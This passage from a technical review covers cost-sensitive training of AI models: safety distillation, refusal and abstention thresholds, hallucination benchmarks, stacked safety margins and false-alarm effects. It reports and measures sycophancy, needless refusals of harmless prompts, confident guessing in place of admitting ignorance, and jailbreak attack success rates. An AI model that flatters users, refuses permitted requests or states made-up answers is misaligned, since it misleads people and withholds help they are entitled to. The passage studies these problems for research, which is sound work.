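The formula needs the teacher's probabilities and not just samples of its text. With samples, each target is either 0 or 1, and the student's probability is always above the one and below the other. The loss then reduces to cross-entropy with a weight of r on every safe sample, which divides the odds of a harmful output by r even for a perfect student. Adding a penalty for expected harm to reverse KL has a similar effect:

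KL(p ‖ q) + λ Σ p(a)h(a)

If h(a) is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for safe ones, the best student's odds of producing a harmful output are the teacher's odds divided by e^λ. A designer who knows λ can reverse either distortion.

Harm in language usually depends on the whole answer, but the divergence compares one token at a time. The word "mix" is harmless in a recipe but may not be in instructions involving bleach. Someone would therefore have to estimate how likely each token is to lead to a harmful answer.

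### The nearest tests

No published work appears to have tested a distillation loss with explicit costs of harm, though several methods come close. *REDistill* (2026) describes decoupled distillation, which splits the KL divergence much as above but separates the correct class from the others, so its weights reflect correctness. *Adaptive Weighting in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) sets out axioms for giving more weight to safer teachers in dangerous contexts. The paper is theoretical, and its safety guarantee assumes that the student ends up matching the weighted teachers.

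In the closest experiment, *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Acoustic Pedestrian Detection* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to detect pedestrians within six metres of a microphone from sound alone, with a teacher that used video. Pedestrians were present in 8.5% of the seconds recorded. All versions of the student, including one trained without a teacher, used balanced sampling and gave pedestrians extra weight in the cross-entropy. One version also used logit adjustment, which shifts a model's raw scores to compensate for a class being rare. The table converts the average results from five recording sessions into errors per 1,000 seconds.

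| Training | Seconds with a missed pedestrian | Seconds with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 15 | 334 |
| Ordinary distillation | 20 | 267 |
| Distillation with logit adjustment | 9 | 424 |

Ordinary distillation lowered the share of pedestrians detected from 82.3% to 76.4%, while logit adjustment raised it to 89.0%. Part of the reason may be that the teacher gave the correct answer a lower average probability when a pedestrian was present than when there was none (about 0.75 versus 0.85). Kim and colleagues don't claim to have proved this.

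The best version depends on the cost ratio. From these figures, ordinary distillation has the lowest total cost if a miss is worth fewer than about 13 false alarms, and logit adjustment does if a miss is worth more than about 16. The paper compares methods by the average of the two accuracies, which implies a ratio of about 11 and so ranks logit adjustment last.

The students' ability to rank seconds with pedestrians above seconds without them barely changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.328 without a teacher, 0.332 with ordinary distillation and 0.333 with logit adjustment. When Kim and colleagues moved the threshold of the student without a teacher until it gave as many false alarms as the ordinary distilled student, it detected 74.9% of pedestrians, close to the 76.4% with ordinary distillation. A designer could therefore have obtained most of the change by moving the threshold after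 training.

Distillation also improved calibration, though it remained poor. The average probability assigned to a pedestrian being present fell from 45% to 40%, but the true frequency was 8.5%.

### What the student inherits

A student that copies its teacher's probabilities also copies the teacher's mistakes. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained over 4,000 models on images, audio and text to measure how much. In their main experiments, teacher and student had the same architecture and starting parameters. They compared each student with two controls. One was trained on the correct labels alone, with the data in a different order. The other was distilled from a teacher that gave every class the same probability.

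The useless teacher often improved accuracy the most, so some of the benefit of distillation comes from softer targets, whatever the teacher knows. This fits the earlier finding by Stanton and colleagues that students can be accurate without closely matching their teachers. Where the real teacher clearly influenced the student, it usually raised the student's agreement with the teacher's wrong answers more than with the right ones. This gap widened as the teacher's weight in the loss increased.

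Students may still copy more correct answers than errors in total. Suppose an independent model already agrees with 95% of a teacher's correct answers but only 40% of its errors. Distillation can then add at most 5 percentage points of agreement on correct answers, compared with 60 on errors. The correct labels also push the student toward the teacher's correct answers, so the teacher has less to add there. The finding still matters for safety because it suggests that errors may make up a disproportionate share of what a student learns from its teacher beyond the labels. If the teacher's errors are mostly in the dangerous direction, many of the student's will be too.

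Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, propose a way to avoid copying a teacher's bias. The teacher predicts the student's errors instead of supplying the answers:

1. The student makes predictions for labeled data, and the designer calculates its errors.
2. The teacher learns to predict those errors from the inputs.
3. The teacher estimates the student's errors on new, unlabeled inputs.
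4. The student adjusts its predictions accordingly, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the teacher is so heavily regularized that it recovers only 80% of any pattern. If a car needs 40 metres to stop, the teacher predicts 32, and a student that copies it also predicts 32, however much data it has. Under the new method, the teacher estimates the student's error instead. If the student predicts 32, its error is 8 metres. The teacher estimates this as 6.4, so the student moves to 38.4, and in the next round to 39.7. The bias shrinks each round because it applies only to the remaining error.

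Yamamoto and Wainwright prove a version of this for a class of statistical models in which the teacher has a fixed bias and its training inputs differ from the student's. With suitable tuning, the student's error shrinks at the best possible rate as data accumulate, while the error of a student that simply copies the teacher never falls below a constant. Experiments on synthetic data and small image collections agreed with the theory.

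The method needs correct labels and a teacher that can be retrained in every round, which rules out using a large language model behind a commercial interface as the teacher. It also cannot correct errors that the teacher cannot detect, such as those caused by a missing input. The "error" in step 1 is the slope of the training loss, so a designer could in principle use an asymmetric loss there.

Some dangerous behavior comes from the student itself. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six language models on written safety reasoning from larger models. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not always produce safer students. When a student gave an unsafe answer, its internal state was closer to that of the model before distillation.

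The method samples eight answers and picks the one least like the original model. With the same layer of the network used for every model, it cut successful attacks by 28 to 35% on three tests, but it also lowered scores on two tests of general ability by 8% and 11%.

### Distilling safety on the student's own answers

Recent safety work accounts for harm through the choice of teacher rather than the choice of divergence. The teacher is usually a frozen copy of the student with a prompt that makes it behave better. Training transfers that behavior to the student, which does not see the prompt.

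Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, apply this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The student gets a multiple-choice question along with a user's incorrect suggestion, and the teacher gets the question alone. The student writes an answer, and the method compares the two models' probabilities for each token in it:

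ln p(token | question with suggestion) − ln q(token | question alone)

The reverse KL is the difference between the student's and the teacher's log probabilities, averaged over the student's own answers. If the student gives a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 0.1%, the token contributes ln 100, or about 4.6, whether or not it is harmful. The choice of prompts is the method's only source of information about which behavior is better.

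After training on 14,222 pairs of prompts, three models gave the user's wrong answer 8.1% of the time on average, down from 15.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers the teacher had written in advance lowered the rate to 11.2%. Jailbreaks are prompts that disguise a harmful request. For these, the teacher was given the plain request, which it already refused. Han and colleagues then trained an attacking model against each defended model. Its attacks succeeded on about 97% of new requests against undefended models, 5% against models with ordinary fine-tuning, and close to none against models trained with the new method. The test had only 100 requests, so small differences between methods are uncertain.

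The new method also reduced general ability less. Fine-tuning against sycophancy lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by 15 to 35 percentage points on three general tests, while the new method kept them within about 7 points. However, in a test of whether models mention relevant dangers, one of three models became worse at handling harmless prompts, scoring 0.81 instead of 0.89. The method also requires more computation, and it works only if some prompt makes the teacher behave correctly.

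In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce the decline in reasoning ability that often comes with safety training. They gave the teacher one extra instruction to encourage refusal on harmful prompts and another to encourage help on harmless ones. They tried 30 refusal instructions and kept the one that most often turned the teacher's unsafe answers into safe ones. The training loss was an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL on the student's own answers.

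Distilling a teacher's probabilities suits this problem because the decision to refuse depends heavily on the first few tokens. In one small model, the gap between teacher and student was largest in the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. Fine-tuning on fixed answers weights every token equally, whereas a divergence is large only where the teacher and student disagree.

The table shows five models before and after training. The figures for harmful answers are averages over three tests. The paper has two sets of harmless prompts, and the refusal figures come from the one with the more natural mix of requests. The reasoning figures are averages over math, science and programming.

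| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless prompts | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% → 15.4% | 0.2% → 7.6% | 51.7 → 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% → 3.9% | 0.0% → 20.8% | 71.4 → 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% → 1.9% | 0.5% → 11.3% | 84.0 → 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% → 32.3% | 0.5% → 8.7% | 61.2 → 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% → 8.8% | 0.5% → 8.1% | 73.0 → 71.8 |

The method scored 4.0 points higher on overall safety and 3.0 points higher on reasoning than fine-tuning on fixed answers to the same prompts. But reasoning fell below its starting level in three of the five models. In the two where it rose, the whole gain came from programming, and all three math and science scores fell slightly. Across four kinds of adaptive attack, the average attack success rate was lower with the method than with fine-tuning in 13 of 20 comparisons. The method did worst against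 an attacker that keeps revising its prompts.

The safety score also gives harmful answers more weight than needless refusals, because it averages three harmful-answer rates and two refusal rates. A one-point rise in all three harmful-answer rates counts only 1.5 times as much as a one-point rise in both refusal rates. If harmful answers had more relative weight, the extra refusals in the table would matter less.

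Distillation that neglects general usefulness can also make a model less safe. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter student learned from a smaller teacher with safety built into its original training. Removing the part of the loss that preserves usefulness lowered the student's usefulness score from 51.1% to 47.4% and raised its vulnerability to attack, measured by a change in success rates, from 9.9% to 13.5%.

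### Theories of the trade-off

Two theoretical papers describe how caution and the ability to recognize danger affect a student. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, reduce a model to two kinds of input, ordinary and hazardous, and two responses, answering and refusing. Reliability R is the probability of answering an ordinary input, and safety S is the probability of refusing a hazardous one. In their model,

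logit(R) + logit(S) = K, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

K measures how well the model distinguishes hazardous inputs from ordinary ones. A cautious bias lowers the log odds of answering by the same amount for every input, so logit(R) falls, logit(S) rises equally, and K stays the same. The bias therefore raises S only by lowering R. The table shows how much R falls at K = 3.47, which the researchers estimated from an earlier refusal experiment, and at a higher K.

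| Safety | Reliability at K = 3.47 | Reliability at K = 5.89 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 98% |
| 95% | 63% | 95% |
| 99% | 25% | 78% |

At the lower K, raising safety from 85% to 99% requires refusing three-quarters of ordinary requests. Better discrimination improves the trade-off, so both probabilities can rise together.

In this theory, a teacher raises the student's K only to the extent that the teacher responds differently to the two kinds of input. A teacher that refuses everything makes the student more cautious but no better at recognizing danger. Dividing a student's odds of answering by a constant, as a uniform harm penalty does, also leaves K unchanged.

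The equation alone is not evidence, because logit(R) and logit(S) add up to some number for any model. The testable claim is that K stays constant when the model's caution changes. When researchers varied a model's refusal threshold in the earlier experiment, the estimates of K had a standard deviation of only 0.16. *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (Yi, Cai et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in a second set of data. Both sets of data concern changes of threshold, so they do not test the theory's predictions about distillation.

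Yi and colleagues also prove a limit that does not depend on the two-state model. It assumes only that the response depends on the input through the network's internal state. If no internal state is more than ten times as likely under one kind of input as under the other, K cannot exceed 2 ln 10, or 4.6, and a model cannot achieve more than 91% on both reliability and safety. In a large network, though, some internal states may occur almost exclusively with one kind of input, which would make the limit too high to be informative.

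Both papers extend the theory to chains of distillation in which each student teaches the next. They predict that if each student is too small relative to its teacher, K falls toward zero over generations, and the models lose the ability to distinguish hazardous requests from ordinary ones. With larger students or closer copying, K can settle at a stable level. In the first paper's model, when there is a strong initial bias toward answering or refusing, the outcome can depend on whether the original teacher's K was high enough.

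## Teaching language models when to abstain and when to refuse

A language model that answers questions can make two pairs of opposite mistakes. It can state something false, or say "I don't know" when it would have been right. It can also help with something harmful, or refuse a harmless request. Whether it should abstain depends on what it knows, while whether it should refuse depends on what people could do with its answer. A model can be too cautious about one and not cautious enough about the other, for instance by refusing ordinary chemistry questions while inventing references.

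### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and takes away k points for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect this many points from answering:

p − k(1 − p)

Abstaining earns zero, so answering is better when

p > k / (1 + k)

This is Elkan's threshold with a cost ratio of k, because a wrong answer is k times as bad as an unnecessary "I don't know". A penalty of 1 requires 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 requires 75% and a penalty of 9 requires 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any answer with a chance of being right is better than abstaining.

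For example, suppose a model is given 100 questions. Its confidence in its answer is 95% on 40 of them, 60% on another 30 and 20% on the remaining 30, and its answers are correct at those rates. The table shows its expected scores.

| Questions it answers | Right | Wrong | No penalty | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 62 | 38 | 62 | 24 | −52 | −280 |
| The 70 with at least 60% confidence | 56 | 14 | 56 | 42 | 14 | −70 |
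| The 40 with 95% confidence | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but its accuracy falls from 62% to 38% as it becomes more careful. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put the most careful version last.

### Why models keep guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that leaderboards that reward guessing over abstaining are a main reason why models still produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a scale from 1 to 10, on which an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

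OpenAI's summary of the paper *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model has slightly higher accuracy, but if a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher under any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer.

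Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions of mainstream benchmarks. A model would be told to answer only if it is more than t confident, and would lose t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. (For a target of 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) They consider it important to state the target openly, because a single model could then adjust its answers and be the best at every target. When the penalty is hidden, a model that answers more readily suits some users, while one that abstains more often suits others.

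They call this adjustment behavioral calibration, and a tester can check it without asking the model for probabilities. Suppose a model answers 400 questions when the target is 90% and 500 when it is 75%. Between 75 and 90 of the extra 100 answers should be right. If only 50 are, the model is overconfident in that range, even if its accuracy over all 500 exceeds 75%.

Errors also arise earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues show that a well-trained model makes mistakes even if the text contains none. Their proof uses the language model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They test this classifier on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. The language model then generates errors at a rate at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus two corrections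 that are usually small.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so no classifier can tell whether they are correct without having seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. One of the two corrections to this bound measures miscalibration, so a miscalibrated model could escape it. For example, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it doesn't imitate the training text.

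What counts as an error depends on the framework. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is a statement that could appear in the source of the training text, so a true statement missing from that source would count as a hallucination. The 2025 analysis is more general and also covers falsehoods in the ordinary sense.

The bound applies to pretraining and doesn't make hallucination permanent. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

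### Objections to penalizing wrong answers

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected in *The Conversation* in 2025 that users would abandon a chatbot that admitted ignorance on, say, 30% of their questions. The objection fairly describes the drawback of abstaining too often, and a company might set a low penalty for wrong answers because of it, but it doesn't justify a penalty of zero. Users may prefer a guess when choosing a film but probably not when checking a drug dose.

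Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their single penalty also ignores the size of an error, so a date off by one day receives the same penalty as one off by a century. They would ideally match the penalty to the likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the application and the user. Their thresholds could even be random, as long as the instructions state them. That is reasonable for a benchmark that tests whether a model can adjust to them, but anyone deploying the model still has to choose a cost ratio for the actual use.

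Penalizing wrong answers also does not give a model knowledge of its own limits. If a model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, raising the penalty only changes whether it answers everything or nothing. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal activity and their replies to direct questions both carry information about whether an answer is correct, which training can use. Letting the model search the web also reduces errors, but a test that marks answers only right or wrong still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

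### Copying someone else's ignorance

Examples in which a person or a larger model says "I don't know" are the obvious way to teach a student model to abstain, but they reflect the writer's knowledge instead of the student's. John Schulman, then at OpenAI, made this argument about behavior cloning in a 2023 lecture. The student learns to state facts confidently without any basis when the writer answers questions the student cannot, and learns to withhold what it knows when the writer abstains on questions the student could answer.

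Suppose the teacher knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and the student to 50, and what one knows is unrelated to what the other knows. Nothing in a new question tells the student whether the teacher would have known the answer. The best imitation is therefore to abstain on 20% of all questions:

| Source of the "I don't know" labels | Right | Wrong | Abstained although it knew | Abstained correctly |
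|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's knowledge | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| The student's knowledge | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The student in the first row abstains at exactly the teacher's rate, yet still guesses on four-fifths of the questions whose answers it hasn't learned. Results with real teachers are better, because the obscure facts one model hasn't learned tend to be missing from the other too. But a larger teacher has usually learned more than its student, so its examples train the student to answer too often.

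Adding the missing facts to the fine-tuning data is not a simple solution either. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information reduced hallucinations at first and increased them later.

### Using the student's own errors

Labels based on the student avoid the mismatch. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) did this in *R-Tuning*, which compares a model's answers with the correct ones and then trains it to express certainty where it was right and uncertainty where it was wrong. A version with an explicit cost ratio could work as follows:

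1. Choose k and calculate the threshold k/(1 + k).
2. Let the student answer each question several times.
3. Where its share of right answers exceeds the threshold, keep a right answer as the target.
4. Elsewhere, make "I don't know" the target.
5. Fine-tune the student, then repeat the sampling, because training changes what it can answer.

The number of samples matters when the penalty is high. If at least nine of ten sampled answers must be right, a question on which the student's true accuracy is 75% still passes about 24% of the time. As with other penalties built into training, changing the ratio requires relabeling and retraining.

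Reinforcement learning can use the scoring rule directly. The model answers a question several times, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the model gives six wrong answers and says "I don't know" twice. If only correct answers earn a reward, all eight attempts score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If wrong answers score −1 and abstentions still score 0, training makes abstaining more likely.

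Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested such a reward in *TruthRL*, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. Across four benchmarks, it reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning and improved truthfulness, a measure that combines right and wrong answers, by 21.1%. With a penalty of one point, guessing raised the expected reward whenever the answer was more than 50% likely to be right, so a medical system would need a larger penalty.

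A large penalty early in training may teach a model to abstain on everything, so that it no longer produces right answers for training to reinforce. If the model gets 20% of the answers right and cannot yet tell which ones, answering earns an average of −0.6 points at k = 1 and −7 at k = 9. Starting with a small penalty and raising it as the model improves should reduce this risk.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) avoid fixing the penalty in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their model states a confidence q with each answer and receives

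c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model thus gains by reporting its confidence honestly and also by choosing the answer most likely to be right. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under a right-or-wrong reward. Accuracy was almost the same.

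This is weighting afterwards applied to language. The designer trains for accurate confidence, and each application then withholds answers below its own threshold.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so a model could expect to gain from guessing only when it was more than 50% confident. All but three of the models tested at launch were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

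The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

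Argon answered 48% of questions correctly and about 2% incorrectly, and gave no full answer to the other 50%. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy to Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79%. Claude Opus 5.5's published results imply an accuracy of about 65%, so Astra's must lie between the two, and it would get between 12% and 21% of questions wrong. Astra therefore answers considerably more questions correctly than Argon, but makes at least six times as many errors.

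The penalty determines which behavior is better. The next table shows scores for three models, recalculated from their published accuracy, guessing rates and net scores. The results are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Model | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Guessing rate | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 3 | Score at k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
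| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.6 | 11% | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2.1 | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 is clearly best when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one. At a penalty of 3, the models are too close to rank. At a penalty of 9, Argon leads, and Fable 5.2 would score higher by abstaining on every question. But the models were not told that the penalty would be 9. With a stated confidence target of 90%, Fable 5.2 might abstain more often and overtake the others. The proposal by Kalai and colleagues would test this ability to adjust abstention to a stated target.

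A low guessing rate is weak evidence of knowledge, since a program that always printed "I don't know" would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, had the third-lowest rate on the updated test, at 8%. On an older version, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B.

Models can sometimes guess less without giving fewer right answers, though. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate on the older version fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. But Argon's low rate came with lower accuracy. It answered 50% of the older questions correctly, five percentage points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

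Another weakness of the rate is that it can rise when a model makes no new errors, because its denominator shrinks as the model learns. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answers one of the nine questions per 100 on which it now gives no full answer. It then has 80 right, 12 wrong and 8 without a full answer, and its guessing rate rises from 57% to 60%.

This matters because the rate now counts toward a widely read ranking. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy a weight of 10% and non-hallucination a weight of 5% in its Intelligence Index. This partly addresses Kalai and colleagues' complaint that mainstream scores ignore guessing. But if non-hallucination means one minus the rate, the extra right answer in this example would slightly lower the model's combined score. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer would avoid this problem.

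### Measuring refusals in both directions

For refusals, the corresponding threshold applies to the probability that an answer will help someone do harm. If harmful help is R times as bad as refusing a harmless request, the model should refuse when that probability exceeds 1/(1 + R).

Training data for refusals are harder to label than data for abstention. A grader can look up whether a birthday is right, but can't always judge a request by its wording, because people with different aims can use the same words. Most people who ask which cleaning products produce toxic gas want to avoid producing it. The harm from answering also varies far more between requests than the harm from giving a wrong date does, so one value of R cannot cover both a rude joke and the design of a pathogen.

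A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) therefore built *XSTest* from 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 prompts that a model should refuse. The harmless prompts include a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Llama 2, with its original safety instructions, completely refused 38% of the harmless prompts.

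Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested many more models in *OR-Bench*, which contains 80,000 harmless prompts that models may mistake for harmful ones. Models that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. This suggests that many of the differences between models came from how readily they refused rather than how well they recognized danger.

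The trade-off persists in newer measurements. When Fu and colleagues distilled safer behavior into Qwen3-1.7B, the rate of harmful answers fell by 45 percentage points, but the rate of needless refusals rose by 20.8. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If they make up 1% of 10,000 requests, the training prevents about 45 harmful answers and causes about 2,060 needless refusals, or about 45 for each harmful answer prevented. If they make up 10%, it causes about four needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented.

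### Grading the answer instead of the request

Refusal training usually teaches a model to either help fully or refuse entirely, depending on whether the request seems innocent or suspicious. This works poorly for dual-use subjects such as biology and computer security, where a general explanation is harmless but detailed instructions may not be.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's alternative in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The company used it to train GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores how helpful the answer is and another scores how well it complies with the safety policy, each from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

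reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer can also earn helpfulness points by explaining why the model will not give certain details and suggesting a safe alternative. With invented scores, four answers to a question about a dangerous chemical might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General explanation and safety advice | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
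| Explanation with some risky details | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The general explanation scores highest, so the model doesn't have to infer who is asking. Abstention has a similar middle ground. A model may assign only 20% probability to someone's exact birthday but 95% to the season, and "sometime in autumn" is then more useful than either guessing the date or answering "I don't know".

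Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with OpenAI's earlier o3 model, and ran controlled experiments that changed only the safety training. In both, safe completions made models more helpful and improved safety, especially on dual-use requests. The remaining unsafe answers were also less severe. The controlled experiments are the stronger evidence, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

The product has no explicit cost ratio. The lowest reward is zero, so a catastrophic answer scores no worse than a useless one. In the invented example, suppose the model is unsure whether the safety grader will give its full instructions a 1 or a 0. Giving them earns a higher expected reward than the 0.6 for a general explanation whenever the chance of a 0 is below 40%. That amounts to a cost ratio of only 1.5 to 1. For severe harms, a designer could subtract a large penalty instead of letting the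 reward stop at zero, or have the grader mark an answer as unsafe even when the probability of harm is small.

Grading each answer separately also misses harm that builds up over a conversation. Someone can ask for the steps of a dangerous procedure one at a time, each harmless alone, so the safety grader's input needs to include the model's earlier answers to that person.

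## What caution costs, and how to check it

Caution prevents accidents that are rare and hard to count, but it also causes problems every day, such as needless braking or refusals. A designer needs to know when a deliberate bias toward caution is justified, and how to tell afterward whether it did more good than harm.

### When a deliberate bias is justified

Before adding a margin to a prediction or an action, a designer should check five conditions:

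- The harm is one-sided in this situation, as it is for braking distances but often not for steering.
- Error remains. If the model is almost exact, a margin adds cost and prevents very little.
- No later stage can apply the costs. If one can, it is usually better to give that stage ordinary probabilities.
- The cautious action is itself safe.
- Nobody downstream needs the unbiased estimate, as Uber does when it sets fares from predicted travel times.

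The fourth condition is easy to overlook. In the earlier example, hitting a pedestrian cost 100 and braking always cost 1, so the threshold for braking was 1%. On a motorway, where the car behind may not stop in time, braking might cost 20, which would raise the threshold to 20%. A car that still used 1% would create danger by braking when the risk of hitting a pedestrian was too low to justify it.

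The burden of proof is on whoever adds the bias. Guler and colleagues quote the economists Keane and Runkle, who argued in 1990 that one can defend biased forecasts as rational by showing that the forecasters' costs of error are asymmetric.

### Margins that add up

Engineers working on different stages of a large system may each add a safety margin without knowing about the others. Suppose a predictor trained with nine-to-one pinball loss outputs the 90% quantile of the braking distance, 46.4 metres. The planner's designers mistake this for an average and add their own 90% margin of 6.4 metres. The car now allows 52.8 metres, which is about the 99.5% quantile. If the predictor also learned from a driver who already left enough room on 90% of stops, there is a third margin.

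| Layers of margin | Distance allowed | Stops left short | Implied cost ratio | Expected cost at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 m | 50% | 1 | 19.9 |
| One | 46.4 m | 10% | 9 | 8.8 |
| Two | 52.8 m | 0.5% | about 190 | 12.9 |
| Three | 59.2 m | 0.006% | about 16,600 | 19.2 |

Nobody chose a ratio of 190 to 1, let alone 16,600 to 1. If the correct ratio is 9 to 1, using three layers of margin is nearly as bad as using none.

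The same thing can happen between companies. Guler and colleagues studied the sales forecasts that a PC manufacturer shared within its supply chain, and estimated that the manufacturer treated forecasting too low as about four times as bad as forecasting too high. If a supplier with the same four-to-one ratio mistook such a forecast for an average and added its own margin, its order would imply a ratio of about 21 to 1, assuming normally distributed errors.

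Adding margins is also wrong when each stage covers a different uncertainty. Suppose the road and the brakes independently cause braking distance to vary, each with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The combined standard deviation is 7.1 metres, so the right margin for a nine-to-one ratio is 9.1 metres. Two separate margins add up to 12.8 metres, which implies a ratio of about 28 to 1.

The simplest remedy is for one stage to apply the margin and the others to pass on unbiased estimates with their uncertainty. If that isn't possible, engineers can still measure the total margin on the finished system by counting how often the car stops short. If they intended 10% and find 0.5%, the system probably contains a second margin.

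### How people respond to false alarms

The calculations so far assume that every false alarm does the same amount of harm. If false alarms also lead people to ignore later warnings, each one makes the true alarms less useful. Suppose a cautious system detects 90% of dangers, but people act on only 60% of its warnings. It then protects them in 54% of cases. A less cautious system that detects 75% of dangers would protect them in 60% of cases if they acted on 80% of its warnings.

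Much of the research on this "cry wolf" effect concerns tornadoes. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*

The strongest evidence that false alarms lead to deaths comes from Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), which compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 with the share of local warnings that had been false. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and expected injuries by 14 to 32%. But casualties are only an indirect measure of how people respond to warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways the analysis did not capture.

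Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 people within a month of a tornado warning in their county and asked what they had done. They estimated that a county false-alarm rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

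It is unclear how this effect would work, because people seem not to know the false-alarm rate where they live. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65% of respondents answered 1 or 2, although the official rate was above 50% in most areas. After Trainor and colleagues controlled for other factors, a county's actual rate did not predict what its residents believed. These findings don't fit well with the usual explanation, that people notice the false alarms and stop trusting the warnings. The researchers urge significant caution in interpreting the result.

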